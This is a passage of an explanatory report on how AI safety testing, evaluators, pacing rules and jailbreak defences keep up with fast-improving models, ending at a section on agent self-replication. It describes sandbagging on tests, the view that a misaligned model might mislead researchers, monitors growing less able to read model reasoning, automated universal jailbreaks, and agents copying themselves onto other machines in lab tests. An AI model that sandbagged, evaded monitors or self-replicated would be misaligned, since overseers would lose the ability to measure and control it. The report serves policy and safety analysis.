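Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. The agreement with Cotra's answer is encouraging but weak evidence, because that answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anyone who thinks a tenfold gain is implausible has a reason to doubt that AI caused most of the doubling.

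By contrast, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own research, according to its October 2026 safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). AI was automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

Automating parts of a project can have a modest effect on the whole. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long, because the other work is no faster. Large gains on individual tasks are therefore compatible with Google's finding. They are harder to reconcile with a tenfold gain in everything researchers do, which is roughly what Cotra's calculation requires.

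The two companies may differ in how they use AI or in how much of the process they have automated. METR's assessment has the advantage of outside investigators, while Google assessed itself. Google's position has also become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. The term here includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which the October report had partly acknowledged. AI could be a major contributor to progress without speeding it up beyond the earlier trend, but Kavukcuoglu also credited it with a faster release schedule.

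The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong, but it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and whether it extends to other companies. If time horizons began to double every two months instead of every four, the agent in the table would go from 0.4% to 50% in six months and reach 99% in a year and a half. However, METR's doubled pace is for a benchmark index, not time horizons, and applies mostly to problems with clear answers. Hacking involves many such problems, so AI progress could speed up sooner there than in work that depends on judgement.

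## Can testing and safety rules keep pace with new models?

A safety test measures the models available at the time, but the safeguards based on it usually have to cover later models too. Whether they can depends on how long the safeguards take to put in place and how much the models improve in the meantime.

Most developers of advanced models follow roughly the same cycle:

1. They choose a threshold, the level of capability at which a model would need extra protection.
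2. They test a model to find out whether it is below the threshold.
3. If it isn't, they decide which safeguards it needs.
4. They build the safeguards and check that they work.
5. They release the model.
6. They test again when they change the model or train a new one.

Running the tests can be one of the quicker steps in assessing a model's risks. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. Anthropic publishes a full report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the report of 14 August 2026 covered the period up to 15 July. METR's reviews of two of the report's sections appeared on 20 October and 5 November, about 14 and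 16 weeks after that cut-off. In between, METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1.

### What a delay costs

Suppose testers measure the best models' time horizon today, and a safeguard designed for that result takes effect L months later. If the time horizon doubles every D months, the best models' time horizon will by then be 2^(L/D) times as long as the testers measured.

| Delay (L) | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
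|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

Only the ratio of L to D matters, so building safeguards twice as fast helps as much as halving the pace of AI progress.

When a time horizon becomes 2.8 times as long, an attack's chance of success can rise by more or less than 2.8 times. If the tested models succeeded at some task 6% of the time, the later ones would succeed 37% of the time under Ord's constant-risk model, but only 12% on METR's curve for Opus 4.5.

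The safeguard also has to work until someone replaces it. If it takes six months to build and stays in use for another six, it will eventually have to handle models released a year after work on it began. If the measured time horizon doubles every four months, it will be eight times as long by then.

The formula assumes smooth progress at a known rate. AISI first estimated that AI hacking capability doubled every 8 months, then revised that to 4.7 months. A team that planned a six-month project around the first estimate would have prepared for models 1.7 times as capable, but the revised estimate implies 2.4 times. Progress may also come in jumps, as it perhaps did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its assessment.

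In other ways the formula is too pessimistic, because some safeguards don't depend on how capable the model is. If a company cancels an old password, no agent can log in with it, however skilled. Other safeguards, such as monitoring systems that use AI to review an agent's actions, improve along with the models. The formula applies best to safeguards that work only while a model lacks some skill, such as a sandbox whose flaws are too hard for the model to find.

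### How tests fall behind

To show that a model is below a threshold, testers need an upper limit on what it can do. They can't get one from a test that the model nearly always passes. Of the six hacking tasks that take experts at least eight hours, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under AISI's usual token limit and the sixth on every attempt without it, so AISI could not tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer tasks.

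METR (2026) had the same problem in June with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on background trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. As tests become too easy to measure a model's limits, outside testers depend more on what the company tells them. For Mythos 5.1, METR's main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

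A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also hit a ceiling and no longer distinguished between models. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

Harder tests would help, but they take time to build. If testers want to time three experts on a 200-hour task, they have to pay for 600 hours of work before they can test any model on it. And if time horizons keep doubling every four months, making the tasks twice as long keeps the test useful for only about four more months.

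Test results can also become outdated when a new version of a model keeps the same name. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete the simulated attack on an industrial control system, but the second did. Anyone designing safeguards based on the first version's results would have wrongly assumed that the model could not complete the attack.

Better harnesses have a similar effect, and users can build them after release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a set of software problems to compare models in a basic harness with the best agents built by outside developers. The gap was largest in late 2024, when better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a basic harness didn't match the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap later narrowed, though AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses had become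 less important or the test had become too easy.

Larger token budgets can also raise scores, and AISI found that recent models benefit more from them than older models do. A fixed token limit therefore understates the capabilities of new models more than those of old ones, and may make progress look slower than it is.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but as of 2025 it had no evidence of them doing so without being told. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by looking weak, since companies give weak models less freedom. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagreed, arguing that such a model might mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waits for a better opportunity.

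### Safety margins and regular tests

The simplest remedy is to start work on a safeguard before models reach the dangerous level, at a lower trigger level. Suppose a model would be dangerous with a time horizon of 40 hours, a safeguard takes six months to build, and testers check for new dangers every six months. In the worst case, a model crosses the trigger just after one test, and the safeguard arrives a year later. If time horizons double every four months, the trigger has to be 5 hours, an eighth of the dangerous level. If they double every eight months, it can be about 14 hours.

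The margin should be wider to allow for measurement error. The top of METR's plausible range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, so a cautious tester might lower the 5-hour trigger to about 2 hours.

The drawback is that developers restrict many models that aren't yet dangerous. They spend money on the safeguards, and some legitimate users lose access to help they need, as Hugging Face's security team did when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company. A margin is also hard to set when nobody knows where the dangerous level is. The 40 hours in the example is arbitrary, and no experiment has established the real figure for any serious harm.

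More frequent tests allow a smaller safety margin. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation that would require risk reports at least every six months and reports of serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. At the current pace, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months. By November, Anthropic's chief executive was also proposing an assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

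Requiring tests for models used internally closes an important gap. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a test required only before release would not have covered them.

Regular checks can also find safeguards that aren't working. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had let contractors exchange 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. The company revised its risk rating after discovering the gap. The users were contractors rather than the general public, which probably limited the danger. But if time horizons double every four months, they grow nearly sevenfold in eleven, and a safety margin won't help while the safeguard is off.

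### Acting on forecasts

A company can gain time by acting when it expects a model to cross a threshold, rather than after a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in November 2026 with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

One way to meet the threshold is for a year to bring as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the rule applies if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

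Anthropic's public account of its position changed quickly. On 26 October, the company warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, although it had not observed a current model that did.

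Allowing forecasts makes sense here because a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have done the accelerated work and built the better model. The measurements are also too imprecise to show exactly when progress crosses a threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic had described the acceleration in August as less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

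Forecasts have drawbacks too. They can be wrong, and a company that expects to lose money by crossing a threshold has a reason to forecast that it won't. They are also hard for outsiders to check. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted them. Zinner points out that the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

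An early trigger is useful only if it leads to action. Anthropic's policy includes plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by people or models, and test its safeguards more aggressively. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." On 10 November, the company was still working out the implications of having met the threshold, so some of the time gained by forecasting had gone into deciding what to do.

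### Outside evaluators

Companies have a financial interest in finding that their models are safe, so outside reviews matter. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments and has become less satisfied with their arguments over about a year.

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic had given three general reasons. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed with the first reason and mostly agreed with the other two. METR thought a very expensive harness, perhaps one that took a vote among a thousand attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable on hour-long tasks, but it thought the model would still be far too weak to pose a sabotage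 risk.

In its next report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

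Each new model makes it harder to argue that models are safe because they are weak. If the models' limits are the main reason for thinking the risk is low, better safeguards or better evidence about their goals will have to replace that reason as the models improve.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. From 15 October, six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Akinai (2026), in *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (in Japanese). It also gave them computers and office space, and gave up any veto over publication of their risk analyses.

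Evaluators inside a company can follow a model through training instead of waiting for a finished version, so people outside the company learn about problems sooner. But these evaluators also learn commercial secrets, and they can't always publish the evidence behind their conclusions. For example, parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research were redacted.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote in September, before the new arrangement began. Giving up the veto answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement, which a bank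 can't do with its regulator.

Anthropic's June proposal would deal with some of this by law. It would require companies to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

### Slowing down

The remaining option is to give safeguards more time by slowing the pace of new models, most directly by holding back a model that does badly in tests. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This suggests that a test can still stop a release at a leading company, though shelving a model doesn't by itself prevent staff from using it.

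*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure its weights and improve its alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27% in six weeks.

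*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to do this, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version as an experiment.

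The wait applies to research, so a company could presumably still sell the model in the meantime. In the formula, the wait lengthens D but does not change L. The value of the wait depends on how much AI is speeding up research, because a company loses little by waiting to use models that barely contribute to its research.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same group to estimate the delay before superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

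| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse.

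These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will automate research. Both analyses also rely on the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. The figures still give a sense of scale. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock's four months is much shorter, although the agency could make up some of the difference by using its power to extend the wait.

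Several critics want much more than the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he favours an immediate pause followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He and these critics disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to make advanced AI safe. A series of short delays could cover much of that time if it is one year, but not if it is ten.

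### Voluntary rules and fears of favouritism

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that, apart from bringing in evaluators, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which the waiting period would slow. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage on its own, but it would be unwise to count on it accepting a much larger one.

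Amodei answers that good practices spread because rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works better for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals copy Anthropic, but considers its safety standards so inadequate that spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the field.

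Binding rules would reduce the penalty for caution, but a company that proposes them can be accused of self-interest. When Anthropic published its June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Testing costs are a heavier burden for small companies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A $50 million bill for tests and audits would be about 0.04% of that, but half the budget of a start-up with $100 million.

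How much safety rules protect leading AI companies from competition depends on which developers they cover. A waiting period only for frontier models would delay the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. Requiring every developer to hire approved evaluators would do more to protect the leaders. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company interested only in protection from competitors would be unlikely to take either position, though Anthropic could still benefit from the rules overall.

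Amodei would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects the decisions to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still immature. He prefers to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Better methods would weaken such a limit by getting more out of the same chips, but a regulator could enforce it without first measuring what the newest model can do.

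## How long do safeguards on released models hold?

Once a company releases a model, any user can look for ways around its safeguards. How long the safeguards hold depends largely on how fast the company can fix the weaknesses people find, and on whether it still controls the model.

### Jailbreaks now take more work

Safeguards can improve quickly when companies invest in them. AISI had experts look for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, using a weakness that was already public. They needed more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak for the later one, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Several companies had added layers of protection, such as monitoring conversations as they happen, and were putting more effort into finding and fixing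 jailbreaks.

That is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort in six months. Even at the fastest pace METR has estimated, AI time horizons grow only about fourfold in that time. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and seven hours is less than a day's work. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the cost of breaking the model rose from about $33 to $1,400, which might put off a casual user but not a criminal group.

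AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards. As the laboratory trial with novices suggests, this doesn't show that a novice could use the answers.

The strength of safeguards varied widely by company and by topic. Some recent models could be jailbroken with basic methods that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. This is partly because companies build some monitoring systems for a single topic, and partly because topics with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Hacking requests are hard to block because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

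More capable models were not much better protected. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097), so a company can't count on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, companies with less protected models could probably catch up by putting more effort into theirs.

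Those results are from 2025, and attack methods have improved since. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one may become a poor measure of protection.

When a company runs a model on its own servers, a jailbreak works only until the company finds and fixes it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find a new universal jailbreak after each fix. If the company takes three days to notice and fix each jailbreak, the model is open to attack about 9% of the time. If it takes 30 days, the model is open to attack half the time. Fast fixes can therefore make up for safeguards that attackers eventually break, as long as the company notices the break.

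Monitoring also has to catch harmful behaviour by the models themselves. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this is getting harder with frontier models, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's written reasoning.

### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of an open-weight model can't make these repairs or ban users. Anyone with the weights can cheaply train away the model's refusals and run it without filters or monitoring. If someone discovers a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work and nobody has to replace them.

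AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these losses as permanent. AISI tested the hacking abilities of two open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the models' safeguards barely hindered the tests.

One safeguard that might survive release is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight models that handle proteins, and that it was selective in what it removed. But the protection might not survive fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), because someone with the right data could put the missing knowledge back. The approach is also less promising for hacking, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to be able to do.

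Open weights also have benefits. An organisation can run the model without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw a model that the organisation depends on. Hugging Face's responders, for example, fell back on GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Most safeguards on a dangerous capability therefore last only until an open-weight model has it. AISI estimates how long that takes by finding the earlier closed model whose results a leading open model matches, then counting the months between their releases.

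| What AISI compared | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | Up to 2025 | About 4 months |
| METR's time horizons | Up to 2025 | At most 8 months |
| Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Individual hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | Just under 7 months |

For hacking, the lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on individual tasks. In the 32-step attack on a company's network, it kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

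Open models also lagged further on METR's long tasks than on general benchmarks. AISI suggests they may have more trouble with long tasks, or their developers may tune them more heavily for popular benchmarks. In either case, general benchmark scores could understate how far an open model trails the frontier in carrying out a long attack.

A shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare, but it doesn't necessarily mean that open models are catching up in capability. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking fell from 8 months to 4.7 over roughly the same period. The earlier lag of about 8 months was therefore one doubling, and the recent lag of about five and a half months is slightly more than one. On this rough calculation, open models stayed about as far behind in doublings, and the lag in months shrank because the frontier moved faster.

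The estimates also cover only past lags, because AISI can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. When AISI published its hacking estimates in July 2026, neither of the open models it had tested matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Another model, Kimi K3, whose developer had announced plans to release its weights, also trailed the leading American models in a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart. The lag after a sudden jump could be longer or shorter than the average.

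### The falling price of an attack

Attacks are also cheaper to run on open models. AISI estimates that one attempt to attack a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

A budget of $1,000 would therefore pay for 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that costs a seventieth as much per attempt can succeed a seventieth as often and still produce as many successes for the money. But extra attempts don't help if the model lacks a necessary skill and fails at the same step every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not itself at the frontier of hacking.

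The price of a given level of performance also falls over time. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an $85 attempt would cost about $6.50 after one year and 50 cents after two.

Some prices have fallen much faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. The cost of a long attack may not fall as quickly as the cost of answering exam questions. Still, if only a well-funded group can afford to attempt an attack many times today, a hobbyist may be able to afford it in two or three years.

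### Buying time to adapt

If dangerous capabilities eventually become cheap and widely available, restrictions can only delay their spread. AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should plan for this instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards.

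Toner's argument depends on the difference between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Training the most advanced models takes enormous computing clusters, which governments can track, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year. Toner says that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. A government that kept trying to block that capability would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

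Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because they need enriched uranium. Even so, controlling these weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) write in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limits on developing and spreading AI become less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that these limits also hold back beneficial uses.

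Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Delaying the release of open models makes the buffer longer, as do tests and forecasts that give earlier warning of a dangerous capability. But a longer buffer reduces harm only if people use it, for example by helping power companies improve their security, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment.

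Suppose a new closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, and defenders need six months to write and install the fixes. If open models can find the same kind of flaw after eight months, the defenders finish two months early. If open models can do it after four months, attackers have two months to exploit whatever is still unpatched.

In practice, some organisations patch much sooner than others. If defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, 25% are still vulnerable after four months and about 6% after eight. Cutting the buffer from eight months to four therefore gives attackers four times as many targets. As in the delay formula, only the ratio of the buffer to the time it takes to fix half the machines matters, so defenders would have to patch twice as fast to get back to 6%.

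Toner accepts that this strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, because the buffer might be too short or several threats might arrive at once. Someone could also find a technique that suddenly makes models whose weights are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer for the new skill.

The argument also applies only to misuse. A model with harmful aims of its own could act on them inside the company that trained it, before anyone else has a copy.

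Toner's disagreement with supporters of stricter controls is partly about wording. Toner finds that many of them, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two, largely because they expect AI to advance very fast and worry about AI takeover as well as misuse. Toner and these supporters still disagree about whether society could become safe enough in that time.

### The race to fix PHP

In October 2026, defenders had to race attackers to fix two flaws in PHP, software that runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that security researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but developers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), that changed in early August 2026, when the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could seize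 control of PHP servers. The main protection had been the difficulty of exploiting the bugs, which disappeared once researchers had a capable enough model.

A small group then spent about ten weeks preparing a fix in secret. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The plan was to get it to the largest web hosts before publishing it on 21 October. The work stayed mostly secret until the day before publication, when details began to leak. Calif itself accidentally published a video of its working attack.

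Publishing a fix also starts a race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, which they can find by comparing the old code with the new. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Amazon said attackers had begun probing four days before the announcement. But officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen an attack succeed, and the German cyber agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

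Five days after the fix came out, attackers had broken into researchers' decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of widespread break-ins. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn an earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

More serious attacks came to light a few days later. The security company Dream investigated a suspected Chinese group that had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*). US federal agencies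 had until 29 October to install the fix, five or six days after most of the break-ins Dream investigated.

The group had started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed the list to 240. It tailored its attack to that type of firewall and used a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control. Dream found signs that the group had used Claude Code and two Chinese AI systems, DeepSeek and Kimi, though it is unclear how much these tools contributed.

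The group broke into 24 of 240 firewalls, a success rate of 10% if it tried them all. The millions of attempts elsewhere produced very few confirmed successes. Careful preparation made far more difference than the number of attempts. A 10% success rate was enough for this group, which seems to have cared mainly about two of its targets. It did nothing with the other 22 except leave itself a way back in.

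By 30 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported that no site running WordPress, the popular website software, had been compromised, although the flaws potentially affected more than 22.6 million internet-facing systems. In early December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline as a costly precaution.

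Whittaker credits the outcome partly to the secret preparation and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. We can't tell from one case how much each contributed, but the luck may not have lasted long. A researcher at the security startup Tolmo said his team had built a working attack in less than a day, and the security firm Trail of Bits said it had one that worked on standard configurations. A less cautious team with the same skills could have done a lot of damage to unpatched servers.

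The fix took ten weeks to prepare. If open models had acquired the same skill eight months after Calif found its attack, users would have had about 25 weeks to install the fix. With a four-month buffer, they would have had about seven. Halving the buffer would have cut the time for installation by more than two thirds, because the fix would still have taken ten weeks to prepare.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

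The PHP case gives some support to the view that AI helps defenders as much as attackers. Defenders used a closed model to develop a working attack before any known criminals had one. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that AI also helped them test the fixes.

Helping attackers and defenders equally doesn't necessarily lead to equal results. Suppose each side needs 20 weeks to find a flaw, and defenders then need 12 more weeks to fix it everywhere. If both sides start at the same time, attackers can exploit the flaw for 12 weeks. If AI cuts the search to two weeks for both, attackers still have 12 weeks to exploit it. But if AI also helps both sides find ten times as many flaws, attackers have ten times as many to exploit.

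The result changes if defenders get the model four months (about 17 weeks) before attackers do. The defenders finish fixing the flaw in week 14, and the attackers don't find it until week 19. Early access for defenders can therefore matter more than whether a model is better at attack or defence. But if repairs take 20 weeks instead of 12, the defenders finish in week 22, three weeks after the attackers find the flaw.

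Defenders are struggling to fix flaws. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. Whittaker reports that the foundation that maintains PHP is receiving more bug reports, while its number of contributors has barely changed. Many servers remained unpatched after the fix came out, and owners of devices that no longer receive updates may have to replace them. Better models could speed up writing and testing fixes, but someone still has to pay for the work.

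Toner considers a related argument, that defenders can use the newest models to protect against attackers who have older ones. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases, but thinks defenders should also prepare in ways that don't rely on AI.

A software fix can reach millions of machines within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute, so it is fortunate that companies have made the most progress against jailbreaks in biology. If an open model with the same dangerous knowledge followed eight months later, there might be time to stockpile masks or start screening more DNA orders, but probably not to develop the universal flu vaccine on Toner's list.

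## Can AI agents copy themselves?

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but not a copy that an agent has set up on somebody else's machine. Agents have set up such copies in laboratory tests, and in one experiment they had to break into the machine first. But the tests leave out much of what an agent would have to do on the open internet, and in most of them researchers told the agent to copy itself.

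AISI worked out what self-replication requires with a method from safety engineering, which starts with an event and works backwards to everything that would have to happen first. The result was UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests based on four capabilities:

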